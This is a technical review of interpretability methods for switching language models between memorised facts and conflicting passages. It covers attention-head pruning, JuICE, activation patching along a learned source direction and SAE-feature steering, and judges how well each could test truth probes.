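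The results were less clear when Jin and colleagues removed the same heads for other kinds of fact. For OPT-1.3B on questions about continents, removing heads to favour the passage cut passage answers from 80.8% to 44.1% and memory answers from 19.2% to 1.6%. More than half of the answers then matched neither source, so the removal seems to have damaged the model's ability to answer rather than switched its source. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may have other functions and that they didn't test how pruning affects the model's original abilities.

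### Heads that carry both sources

An influential head can support either memory or the passage, depending on how the passage is written, contrary to the earlier idea that each such head serves a single source. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared one-sentence passages with fluent paragraphs that argue for the wrong answer. In Gemma-2b, they picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the passage answer when the passage was one sentence. By that measure, all four are memory heads. With a paragraph, removing either of two of these heads still raised the passage answer's probability, by 0.04 and 0.08. Removing either of the other two lowered it, by 0.17 and 0.13, and made the memory answer more likely.

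Li and colleagues conclude that the same head can contribute to both sources, and that its role depends on what it receives from earlier layers. Damage from removing heads may explain part of the reversal. With a persuasive paragraph, the memory answer starts with a probability of only 0.03, so it has little room to fall, and removing nearly any attention or feed-forward block made it more likely. But two heads kept their role, so damage isn't the whole explanation.

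Interventions that help separately can also interfere with each other. Using paragraphs as passages, Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the memory answer, then removed several at once. Removing the best head raised the probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

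They explain this with a two-layer transformer that has one head in each layer. The layer 1 head copies information about each token to the next position. The layer 2 head uses these copies to find the passage answer, but it also stores facts. When the passage answer dominates, both look like context heads, so a researcher who wants the memory answer would remove both. But with only the layer 1 head removed, the layer 2 head can't find the passage answer and supplies the stored fact instead, so removing both deletes the memory answer.

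Their method, JuICE (short for Just Run Twice), is meant to avoid this. It first tests heads individually on four examples covering different kinds of conflict, and keeps a small number that never make the desired answer less likely, whichever kind of passage the prompt contains. It then runs the model once without changes and saves the outputs of the chosen heads. In a second run, it adds a scaled copy of each saved output:

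new output = output in the second run + α × saved output

With a single head and α = −1, subtracting the saved output is the same as zeroing the head, because its output is the same in both runs. With several heads, the outputs can differ between runs. In the two-layer example, subtracting the layer 2 head's saved output removes the passage answer it carried in the first run but leaves the fact it supplies in the second.

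JuICE does much better than removing heads in a single run. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers from Gemma-2b, averaged over six kinds of fact. The passages are false, so a correct answer has to come from memory. The heads for JuICE were chosen using only questions about capitals.

| | No passage | One sentence | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
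| Pruning as in Jin and colleagues | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE's heads, single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

In the other direction, JuICE raised the average rate of passage answers from between 35% and 45% to about 66% in three models.

The "no passage" column matters most for a test of truth probes. Pruning was supposed to make Gemma-2b rely on its memory, but it cut the model's accuracy from 78.1% to 61.2% when memory was its only source. For book authors, accuracy dropped from 73.0% to 33.3%. The pruned heads must have done more than interfere with recall. Pruning doesn't always do this much harm. In the other two models that Li and colleagues report in the same comparison, average accuracy without a passage changed by only about two percentage points.

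JuICE avoids that harm, but it may still change more than the source. It also selects heads for making one answer more likely, and subtracting their saved outputs may remove the information that London appeared in the passage. Because the saved outputs differ for each prompt, the statements about Paris and London would receive different changes, which might not cancel in the truth margin.

### Wording, stored facts and feed-forward blocks

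Attention heads only partly determine which of the two answers a model gives. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the experiments of Yu and colleagues without the head interventions, on 31 models including the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Larger models generally gave more memory answers. Most models also gave more memory answers to questions about countries that appear more often in text, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not show this effect. Post-training had no consistent effect. On questions about capitals, the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models gave memory answers 41 percentage points more often than their base versions, while the post-trained Qwen3 models gave them 10 points less often.

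Fouilhé and colleagues also show why a low rate of memory answers can mislead. GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models almost never gave the true author of a book when the passage named someone else. But they couldn't name the author without a passage either, and no switch can make a model recall a fact it never stored.

Qwen3-14B's rate of answering from memory differed by as much as 95 percentage points depending on whether the prompt used a question-and-answer format or a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". This is a problem for testing truth probes because researchers choose heads using questions, while the probe scores complete statements. Heads that change the answer to "What is the capital of France?" may do little when the prompt ends with "The capital of France is Paris".

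*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) suggests that following a passage can involve suppressing recall. The study used models that accept both images and text. Each prompt contained a false sentence about a celebrity, building or artwork, then either named the subject or showed a picture of it. When asked for the artist of a work, Gemma-3-12B gave the memory answer 5.6% of the time if the prompt named the work and 37.4% of the time if it showed a picture.

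Paraselli and colleagues removed the feed-forward blocks' contributions at the tokens for the named or pictured item, five layers at a time. They measured the effect with a margin:

log P(memory answer) − log P(passage answer)

Removing early or middle blocks moved this margin strongly towards the passage answer for pictures. It made much less difference for names, perhaps because those blocks were already contributing little recall.

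A second experiment suggests why. When Paraselli and colleagues stopped the tokens of a name from attending to the passage, the margin moved strongly towards the memory answer. The effect mostly disappeared when they also restored the feed-forward outputs from an ordinary run. It seems that attention to the passage normally weakens recall of the stored fact, and that blocking this attention restores the recall. The margin can also move because both answers lose probability to something unrelated, but Paraselli and colleagues checked for this and found little of it.

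### Deleting an answer or switching a choice

The test assumes that the information supporting Paris and London survives the switch. If removing the heads deletes some of that information, the reading along a direction can change even if the direction doesn't encode which source the model is using.

In the additive model, such a direction has g = 0, so Paris's score is k + a and London's is k + b. A researcher creates memory mode by removing heads that carry London, which reduces the passage's contribution from b to b′. Removing heads that carry Paris creates passage mode and reduces memory's contribution from a to a′.

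| | Memory mode | Passage mode |
|---|---|---|
| Score for Paris | k + a | k + a′ |
| Score for London | k + b′ | k + b |
| Truth margin | a − b′ | a′ − b |

The margin shift is then

(a − b′) − (a′ − b) = (a − a′) + (b − b′)

Both terms are positive, so removing the heads produces a positive shift even if the direction does not track the source in use. If the removals are complete, a′ and b′ are zero, and the margin is a in memory mode and −b in passage mode. The margin therefore changes sign, as it would for a direction that does track the source in use.

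Checking whether Paris falls by as much as London rises can fail to reveal this when the researcher deletes both answers. If both deletions are complete and a = b = 1.0, Paris falls by 1.0, London rises by 1.0 and Rome does not change. The six scores would then give g = 1.0, although the true value of g is zero.

Removing heads also weakens the argument that the effect of matching words cancels out in the shift. If switching to memory mode disables the heads that copy repeated text, London's match with the passage can raise its score in passage mode but not in memory mode.

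Scoring the same statements without any intervention helps to separate the explanations, because it shows whether removing heads changes the score of the answer whose heads are left intact. Suppose the model answers London with all its heads in place, and Paris once the researcher removes the context heads. If g is zero, London's score falls and Paris's score stays the same. If the direction tracks the source in use, Paris's score rises by g, even though the researcher didn't touch the heads that carry Paris.

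A rise in that score isn't conclusive, because removing one answer can strengthen the recall of the other. A higher score for Paris could mean that the model is recalling Paris more strongly. Recall was strengthened in this way in Paraselli and colleagues' attention-blocking experiment, and the same happens in Li and colleagues' two-layer example. If the score doesn't rise, the result is easier to interpret, provided that the intervention could affect the activations the probe reads, including through a head's direct effect on the probe score.

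A jump in the number of answers that match neither source, as in OPT-1.3B on continents, also suggests that the intervention has destroyed information. So does a loss of accuracy when there is no passage. For memory mode, a researcher can leave the intervention on and ask which city the passage names as the capital. If the model still answers London, the passage's claim has survived. This question changes the prompt, so it tests the intervention and not the probe.

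One might object that a switch that leaves both answers intact is an artificial goal. In Jin and colleagues' account, no separate part of the model chooses a source, and the answer depends on which group of heads contributes more. Paraselli and colleagues' results suggest that an unmodified model may also recall Paris only weakly when it follows the passage. If so, some loss of the memory answer is a normal part of passage mode, and an intervention that prevented it would create an unnatural state.

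This objection is fair, and it limits a truth probe's practical use, because a probe can't recover a fact that the model hasn't recalled on that run. But the two explanations still differ. If Paris's score falls because the model's recall of Paris is weaker, the direction may still track stored facts. If the direction tracks the source in use, Paris's score would fall even with the recall fully intact. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher needs to change the source without weakening either answer. The best candidate so far for doing this is a single direction in activation space that appears to control which source the model uses.

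## Switching the source by patching activations

Activation patching copies activations from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another, to see whether the answer changes. The run that supplies the activations is the donor, and the run that receives them is the recipient. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with two landmarks:

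1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head's output.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component's activation with the stored one.
3. Check whether the model now answers Paris instead of Rome.

If the model answers Paris, the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are. Researchers can patch a single component, the whole residual stream at one position, or one direction within that stream.

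### Why the two prompts have to match

Suppose the donor run for the France item contains the question without a passage, and the model answers Paris. Copying the final token's residual stream from a late layer of that run into the recipient run will probably make the model answer Paris there too, even though the recipient's passage names London. But the copied stream may already contain Paris, in which case the recipient run got the answer from the donor run instead of retrieving it from memory. A truth probe might then score Paris higher just because the patch inserted it.

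It helps if both prompts contain the same passage and question and differ only in an instruction to use memory or the passage. The activations then differ only because of the instruction and what the model has done in response to it. The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of prompts, because the difference may reflect only the intended source in early layers but includes the answer in later ones, where a model following an instruction to ignore the passage has already retrieved Paris.

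A donor run about another country can show what a patch carries. For example, the donor run might answer a question about the capital of Italy from memory. If the patched France run then gives Paris, the patch carried the intended source, but if it gives Rome, the patch carried the donor's answer.

Mismatched donors can be a problem even when the patch is meant to carry an answer. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied conflicts within a model's memory, with no passage involved. They trained GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B on biographies of fictional people, some of whom had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer. To push a model towards one university, they patched in activations from a prompt about someone else who had gone there. They argue that the differences between the two people add noise and weaken the evidence about which components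 matter.

Their remedy is to run the same prompt through a second copy of the model, trained without the contradictions, and copy the activations from there. Patching in activations for the correct fact could steer the first model towards it. This patch supplies a particular answer, so it doesn't switch the model between memory and passage. But if the second copy were instead fine-tuned to ignore passages, both runs of a conflict item could use the same prompt. The two models might also differ in other ways, and the patch would carry over those differences.

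### Finding the layers that carry the instruction

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) used matched pairs of prompts to look for the place in a model where it selects between memory and the passage. Each prompt has a passage, a question and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to consider only the passage. The passages are paragraphs that a language model wrote to support false answers about 23 kinds of fact.

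They needed a model that could follow both instructions reliably, so they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples, adjusting only its attention weights. They measured success by pair accuracy:

pair accuracy = share of items where the model gives the passage answer when told to use the passage *and* the memory answer when told to ignore it

A model that always follows the passage scores zero. This measure also suits tests of truth probes, since a conflict item is usable only if the model switches both ways. The fine-tuned model scored about 90% on new items of the same kind, and the original model scored about 88% when its prompt included ten worked examples. Both did worse on items that required an extra reasoning step, and much worse on arithmetic.

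Minder and colleagues then patched the outputs of attention blocks at the final token. They compared several kinds of donor and recipient, shown here with the answers each run gives before patching:

| What the patch should locate | Donor | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| The intended source | Passage says London; ignore it; capital of France? (Paris) | Passage says London; use only the passage; capital of France? (London) |
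| The memory answer | Passage says London; ignore it; capital of France? (Paris) | Passage says London; ignore it; capital of Italy? (Rome) |
| The passage answer | Passage says London; use only the passage; capital of France? (London) | Passage says Rome; use only the passage; capital of France? (Rome) |

They ran the comparison in the top row in both directions, from memory to the passage and back.

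Trying every combination of layers is impractical, because a model with 32 layers has over four billion of them. Their search needs a number of runs that grows only in proportion to the number of layers. It relies on a technique that uses the model itself to translate the residual stream at an intermediate layer into probabilities for each token. The search has three steps:

1. Patch layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on, until the donor's answer reaches a probability of 0.88 at some layer.
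2. Drop layers from the start of this range for as long as the probability stays that high.
3. If the donor's answer still doesn't lead clearly in the final output, add the later layers that suppress it, one at a time.

In the fine-tuned Llama model, patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in both directions. These layers seem to encode which source to use rather than the answer itself, with later layers retrieving the answer. When the patch switched the model to the passage, the passage answer remained improbable until after layer 24.

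Minder and colleagues could transfer a different passage answer by patching only layers after 23, but they couldn't transfer a passage answer or a memory answer without patching layer 24. They suggest that this layer loads one answer or the other depending on the intended source.

The case is weaker for memory. According to the paper, the model brings in the memory answer mainly in layers 13 to 18, and to some extent in layer 24. These layers overlap with those that carry the intended source, so a patch covering layers 12 to 16 may transfer part of the memory answer, Paris, along with the instruction to use memory.

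### A single direction that sets the source

If layers 12 to 16 determine which source the rest of the model uses, a single number might be enough to encode that choice. Minder and colleagues looked for a direction along which the residual stream stores that number. They searched after layer 16, the last in the range.

Let u be a vector of length 1, and let hₜ and hₛ be the residual streams of the recipient and the donor at the final token. The matrix

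P = uuᵀ

picks out the part of any vector that lies along u. (P here is unrelated to the passage term in the additive model.) With I as the identity matrix, the recipient's stream splits into two parts:

hₜ = (I − P)hₜ + Phₜ

The patch keeps the part at right angles to u and takes the part along u from the donor:

h̃ₜ = (I − P)hₜ + Phₛ

To find u, Minder and colleagues froze the model's weights and minimised

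J(P) = −(1/N) Σ log p̃(aₛ | t; P, s)

where s and t are the donor and recipient prompts, aₛ is the donor's answer, p̃ is the probability that the patched model gives it, and the sum runs over N matched pairs. The loss is low when changing the recipient along u is enough to make it give the donor's answer. They used pairs in both directions, and only items that the model answered correctly under both instructions.

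Once they had u, they no longer needed a donor. They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value along u by hand:

h̃ = (I − P)h + cu, with c = 6 for the passage and c = −6 for memory

They chose c = 6 and c = −6 by trying values on a separate set of items. With c = 6, the model should answer London to the France item, and with c = −6 it should answer Paris. This method suits testing a truth probe because the text is identical in both modes and both runs receive the same kind of intervention. However, the prompt still includes a request to consider the passage, so memory mode conflicts with that request.

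Steering the fine-tuned model this way gave a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for the same model with written instructions. The direction also worked in models not used in the search. In the original instruct model, without fine-tuning or examples, steering reached 73%, well above the model's result with written instructions. The base model, which has no training in following instructions, scored 0% without examples. With ten examples in the prompt, the steered base model did better than it did with written instructions, and better than the steered fine-tuned model. Steering was relatively ineffective in a fine-tuned version of the base model.

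The models also vary along u without steering. Minder and colleagues measured the distance between a model's average values along u under the two instructions. Across their Llama set-ups, this distance had a correlation of 0.908 with pair accuracy.

They repeated the procedure on Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B and found a working direction in each, with correlations above 0.87. Each model needs its own direction and settings. The settings were 5 for memory and −5 for the passage in Mistral, and −100 for memory and 150 for the passage in Gemma-2. The signs are arbitrary, because reversing u reverses them.

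An accuracy of 83% isn't obviously better than what removing heads achieves. Jin and colleagues' pruning rates imply that at least 82.5% of their items switched both ways, if both rates cover the same items. The models and questions were different, so the comparison is rough. The main reason to prefer a direction is that it disturbs less of the information the probe might read.

### Why a direction suits the test

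Minder and colleagues set the value along one direction to −6 for every item in memory mode, whether the answer was Paris, Rome or the maker of a computer. A value that is the same for every item can't encode the answer. It can make later layers use memory, but they have to get the answer from elsewhere. A patch that encodes Paris can supply the answer itself, and so can one that copies the whole residual stream from another run.

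The setting also leaves most of the model's activations alone, since it changes only one direction out of thousands, at one token. Attention only brings information forward from earlier positions, so a change at the final token can't affect what the model computed at "France" in the question or "London" in the passage. Later heads can still use the information at both positions. This avoids much of the problem with removing heads, where a truth margin can shift because one of the answers is no longer available.

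Patching doesn't avoid the problem completely, because once the later layers respond, one answer will be more prominent at the final token than the other. A direction that tracks only stored facts could still give Paris a higher score when the model is recalling it. Because the setting is the same for every statement, it can't change the truth margin at layer 16 itself, so the probe has to read a later layer.

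A switch at the final token is also limited in what it can restore. In Paraselli and colleagues' experiments, attention to a false sentence weakened recall at the tokens for the subject's name, which come before the final token.

If Llama works the same way, memory mode relies on a weakened memory of Paris, since the switch comes too late to strengthen it. This might explain some of the items that don't switch. But most items do switch, so enough of the memory answer usually remains. Paraselli and colleagues also found that the weakening isn't universal. When the prompt showed a picture of the subject instead of naming it, blocking attention to the passage had only a small effect.

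Minder and colleagues found u by contrasting instructions to ignore a passage with instructions to rely on it. People usually tell someone to ignore a document because it is unreliable, so u may also represent the passage as false. A truth direction could respond to that without tracking which source the model is using. Minder and colleagues leave open whether u affects other behaviour, such as following instructions in general. They also found that steering works best when the model can copy the answer from the passage. The France item allows this, but an item that requires reasoning from the passage might not switch as well.

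### Pathways the model doesn't normally use

Makelov and colleagues object, more generally, that patching along a learned direction can change the answer as intended even if the model never uses that direction to carry the relevant information.

A patch along a direction v works only if the donor and recipient have different values along v and later parts of the model respond to changes along v. But v can be the sum of two unrelated directions that each meet only one of these conditions. Makelov and colleagues call a direction disconnected if nothing later in the model responds to it, although its value may differ between prompts. They call a direction dormant if the model would respond to it but its value hardly varies in ordinary runs. Patching along the sum uses the variation in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

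They demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns a number x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and computes its output as

y = 2h₂ + h₃

where h₂ and h₃ are the second and third entries. The output is therefore always x. The first entry is disconnected, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the input through to the output.

Now take a donor with x = 5, a recipient with x = 1 and the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Their values along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds

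(4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0)

to the recipient's hidden vector (1, 0, 1). The result is (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. That is exactly the donor's output, although v has no component along the third entry, the only one that normally carries the signal.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. Their sentences introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model normally completes them with Mary. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, trying to make the model prefer John. They learned the directions with distributed alignment search, which Minder and colleagues built on. The table shows how much each patch reduced Mary's lead in logits, where 100% would remove the lead.

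| What they patched at the final token in layer 8 | All of it | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations of the feed-forward block | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The feed-forward direction looks less important when compared with the whole block. Copying all the block's activations slightly increased Mary's lead, and removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect. Earlier work had also found that this block contributes little to the task.

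One reply is that the source direction lies in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. The feed-forward block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on later computation. The architecture doesn't force the residual stream to have such unused dimensions. In the table, the residual direction keeps most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and Makelov and colleagues give other evidence that the model uses this direction.

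The high correlation that Minder and colleagues found is less convincing evidence that the direction isn't illusory. The value along u changes with the instruction, and changes more in models that follow the instruction well. But the value along an illusory direction would also differ between the two instructions, because of the direction's disconnected part. Successful transfer to other models doesn't settle the question either, since models from the same family could share a dormant pathway.

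Another response is to question whether the effect is an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) mentions a 2024 reply in which Wu and colleagues argue that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues themselves concede that the labels in their tiny network are partly arbitrary, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden vector makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. They add that in a real model, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

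If patching switches the source through a pathway that is normally inactive, that may not matter to someone who only wants to control a model's answers. It matters more for a truth probe, because the test is meant to show how the truth direction behaves when a model changes its source in the ordinary way. The patch could shift the truth margin when an ordinary switch would not, or prevent a shift that an ordinary switch would cause.

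### Comparing the direction with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check that doesn't require knowing which directions are dormant. It compares the effect of patching a direction with the effect of copying the model's whole state at the same place. Copying the whole state involves no training and transfers only what the model computed, so its effect is a fair measure of what the model does there.

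A direction can beat the whole state because of simple geometry. Let Δ be the difference between the donor's and the recipient's states, and let w be the gradient, which says how much the output responds to a small change in each entry of the state. For small changes,

effect of the whole state = w·Δ

effect of a direction d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between w and Δ, about (0.92, 0.38), has a larger effect, about 1.21, because it leaves out a part of the change that would have reduced the effect. If w is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe.

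The loss used for training can favour such directions. Cross-entropy, the kind of loss in J(P), keeps falling as a direction makes the donor's answer more probable, even after the direction's effect exceeds that of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions with cross-entropy at 18,221 places inside six small models. At 16,489 of these places, the direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state.

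In one example from Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state at one word of a film review moved the answer 9% of the way to the donor's answer. Using a trained direction at the same word moved it 86% of the way. Most of the extra effect came from later attention heads attending more to the patched word. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights at their unpatched values, the effect of the direction dropped to 9%.

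Minder and colleagues didn't make this comparison for u, but in an early experiment they copied the whole residual stream between matched prompts. This switched the source in the fine-tuned Llama model once they patched at about layer 16. So the model carries the intended source at that point, and u isn't creating a switch where none exists. Setting u could still cause a larger change than the model ever produces by itself, particularly as the settings of 6 and −6 don't come from any actual run.

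For the France item, the check starts with a matched pair and the quantity

log p(Paris) − log p(London)

The researcher measures how much the margin changes when patching only along u, and divides this by the change from copying the whole state at layer 16. A ratio close to 1 suggests that u has about the same effect as the model's own state. A much larger ratio means that training has found a direction with a stronger effect than the model's own state at that layer, and the resulting margin shift may be larger than any that occurs in ordinary use. If patching along u has an effect but copying the whole state has none, the switch isn't evidence that the model sets the source there. The researcher should also compare 6 and −6 with the values that the model reaches under written instructions.

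Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend holding attention fixed. In a source switch, this could remove a normal effect, because in Minder and colleagues' account the intended source works by changing what attention brings in from layer 24 onward. It therefore makes sense to hold attention fixed for the whole-state patch too, and see whether u loses a much larger share of its effect than the whole-state patch does.

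If u turns out to be too strong, the researcher can retrain it with a loss that penalises effects above or below that of the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz did this, the effects of the new directions came close to those of the whole state. A simpler option is to subtract the average activation under one instruction from the average under the other. Directions made this way also came close, but Tanyel and Ayvaz left out the task with Mary and John because the type of prompt doesn't determine the answer there. The same is true of conflict items, where the answer under "use memory" is Paris in one item and Rome in another, so the researcher would need to test the simpler direction separately.

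## Switching the source with sparse-autoencoder features

The direction u that Minder and colleagues found spreads over thousands of entries of the residual stream, so a researcher who moves along it can't easily tell what else changes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a residual stream vector as a sum of a few parts, called features, chosen from many thousands. If some of those features control which source a model uses, a researcher could change them and leave the rest alone.

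### Encoder, decoder and features

The encoder turns a residual stream vector h into a much longer vector z:

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + b′)

The SAE learns W, b and b′ in training, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. The decoder then rebuilds h:

ĥ = b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ

Each f is a feature, a fixed vector with the same dimension as h. The matching z is the feature's activation, which measures how much of that feature is present. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by reading the text that activates it. For example, one feature might be active whenever the text is about Paris.

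Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise a loss, which Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, write as

‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity loss, the sum of the activations multiplied by β. It pushes most activations to zero. Some SAEs drop this term and keep only the largest few activations.

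A single entry of the residual stream usually helps represent many unrelated things. An SAE has far more features than the stream has entries, and only a few are active at once. This is meant to let each feature specialise, but SAEs often split one concept across several similar features.

### How SpARE chooses and edits features

*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) presents SpARE, a four-step method that uses SAE features to switch models between memory and the passage.

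They ran each model on conflict items and sorted the runs by the answer the model gave. Each prompt began with three worked examples in which the passage agreed with memory, so the examples didn't favour either source. They encoded the residual stream at the final token of each prompt and averaged the activations within each group. The averages are weighted by the model's confidence in its answer, but the printed formula, a ratio of log probabilities, gives confident answers less weight.

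**Pick the features.** For each feature, they measured the mutual information between its activation Z and the source Y that the model followed:

I(Z; Y) = Σ P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / (P(z)P(y))]

This score is zero when knowing the activation doesn't help predict the source. They kept features in rank order until their scores made up a set share of the total for all features, which was 7% for Llama3-8B, 6% for Llama2-7B and 1% for Gemma2-9B. In layer 24 of Gemma2-9B, that left 60 of 131,072 features.

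The method builds one vector for each source. The passage vector z_C contains the average activation of each chosen feature that was more active when the model followed the passage, and zeros elsewhere. The memory vector z_M is built the same way from the chosen features that were more active when the model followed its memory. In layer 24 of Gemma2-9B, 42 of the chosen features went into the passage vector and 18 into the memory vector.

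**Edit the residual stream.** To push the model towards memory, SpARE removes passage features and adds memory features. For the i-th feature, the amounts are

zᵢ⁻ = min(zᵢ, z_Cᵢ)

zᵢ⁺ = max(z_Mᵢ − zᵢ, 0)

SpARE decodes both sets of amounts with the decoder g and adds the result to the residual stream with strength α:

h′ = h + α(−g(z⁻) + g(z⁺))

To push towards the passage, z_C and z_M swap places.

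Suppose a passage feature has an average of 2.0 in z_C and an activation of 3.0 in the France item. SpARE removes the smaller of the two values, 2.0. If the activation were only 0.5, SpARE would remove 0.5, because activations can't be negative. For a memory feature with an average of 1.5 and an activation of 0.4, SpARE adds the difference, 1.1. If the activation were already 2.0, SpARE would add nothing.

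These limits hold only when α is 1. Zhao and colleagues chose α = 2 for Llama3-8B, so the passage feature would lose 4.0, more than its whole activation. They used 2.2 for Llama2-7B. For Gemma2-9B, they used 3 to steer towards the passage and 1.8 to steer towards memory. As with Minder and colleagues' settings, these strengths may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself.

Zhao and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which they changed the activations in z, decoded them and replaced h with the result. Accuracy fell almost to zero. An SAE never rebuilds h exactly, so the replacement discards whatever the SAE missed. Adding the edit to the original h keeps that information. Adding the edit also lets the researcher set α above 1, whereas editing z directly with such an α would make some activations negative.

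### Results from 2024

Zhao and colleagues tested SpARE on NQSwap, which uses the name substitutions of Longpre and colleagues, and Macnoise, a 2024 dataset. Both pair questions with contradicting passages. They edited layers 12 to 15 of Llama2-7B, layers 13 to 16 of Llama3-8B, and layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 of Gemma2-9B, at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the target.

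| Dataset and model | Memory answers, unsteered | Memory answers, steered to memory | Passage answers, unsteered | Passage answers, steered to passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQSwap, Llama3-8B | 26.63 | 47.51 | 42.69 | 77.69 |
| NQSwap, Llama2-7B | 22.23 | 43.76 | 41.67 | 69.32 |
| NQSwap, Gemma2-9B | 26.32 | 44.11 | 45.96 | 73.78 |
| Macnoise, Llama3-8B | 18.96 | 30.72 | 69.36 | 92.24 |
| Macnoise, Llama2-7B | 22.37 | 35.43 | 62.38 | 87.30 |
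| Macnoise, Gemma2-9B | 17.06 | 35.53 | 59.25 | 87.96 |

SpARE raised the rate of the target answer in every case, but steering towards memory always produced the memory answer on fewer than half of the items. Zhao and colleagues report that every method they tried was worse at turning passage answers into memory answers than at doing the reverse. The next table compares the methods on NQSwap with Llama3-8B.

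| Method | Memory answers | Passage answers |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.63 | 42.69 |
| TaskVec: replace the residual stream with an average from other items | 24.16 | 41.88 |
| ActAdd: add the difference between the two groups' average residual streams | 37.87 | 51.91 |
| SEA: edit activations using preferred and unwanted outputs (non-linear version) | 13.64 | 57.08 |
| DoLa: contrast the predictions of earlier and later layers | 25.53 | 44.29 |
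| CAD: contrast predictions with and without the passage | 33.72 | 65.65 |
| Worked examples that follow the target source | 43.73 | 73.35 |
| SpARE | 47.51 | 77.69 |

Worked examples came closest to SpARE, but they change the prompt, so they can't serve as a switch for testing a truth probe.

The ablations, which leave out parts of the method, are more worrying. When Zhao and colleagues removed the features of the unwanted source without adding any for the other, the models gave neither the memory answer nor the passage answer on any item. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that SpARE effectively removes the features behind the original behaviour. But if the passage features only selected the passage, the model should answer from memory once they are removed. Either these features carry something that both answers need, or removing them damages the residual stream, which the added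 features repair in the full method.

Adding features without removing any did worse than no steering. Making the same edit to every item, regardless of its current activations, had almost no effect.

Some evidence suggests that the full method imitates an ordinary change of source. Zhao and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the residual stream, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. In unsteered runs, kurtosis from layer 19 onwards was higher when the model followed the passage than when it relied on memory. Steering Llama3-8B at layer 15 towards the passage raised kurtosis in those layers, and steering it towards memory lowered it. However, kurtosis is only one property of the activations, and many other edits could change it in the same way.

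### Are the highest-ranked features the best ones?

SpARE is based on the assumption that the features most closely associated with the model's choice are the best ones for changing it. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption for SpARE and three other ways of ranking features. As they increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500, success rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell. They also built 32 sets of 100 features, each combining the top 50 with 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100.

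They attribute this to feature splitting. If an SAE divides one concept among several features, some of them may rank low despite having a similar effect on the output. They therefore start with high-ranked features and add the features whose vectors point in the most similar directions, giving less weight to those that are less similar. On NQSwap, where they steered only towards the passage, this raised SpARE's success rate from 69.71% to 71.34% in Llama2-7B and from 61.33% to 62.88% in Gemma3-12B. In Gemma2-2B, the gain was only 0.3 percentage points, well within the variation between repeated runs.

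These gains are small, and the same experiments raise doubts about how much SAEs help. Adding the plain difference between average activations brought Gemma2-2B to 60.34%, slightly above SpARE's 59.79%. In Llama2-7B, the plain difference reached 63.61%, about 6 points below SpARE. Zhao and colleagues had found a gap of about 22 points between SpARE and ActAdd, a very similar method, on the same model and dataset. The advantage of SAE features seems to depend heavily on how carefully researchers set up the alternative.

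### Features that describe and features that act

A feature may describe the input well without affecting the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Arad and colleagues that distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model produces. An input feature might be active whenever a passage is badly written. If models tend to distrust such passages, the feature would have high mutual information with the source, but adding it to the residual stream might have no effect.

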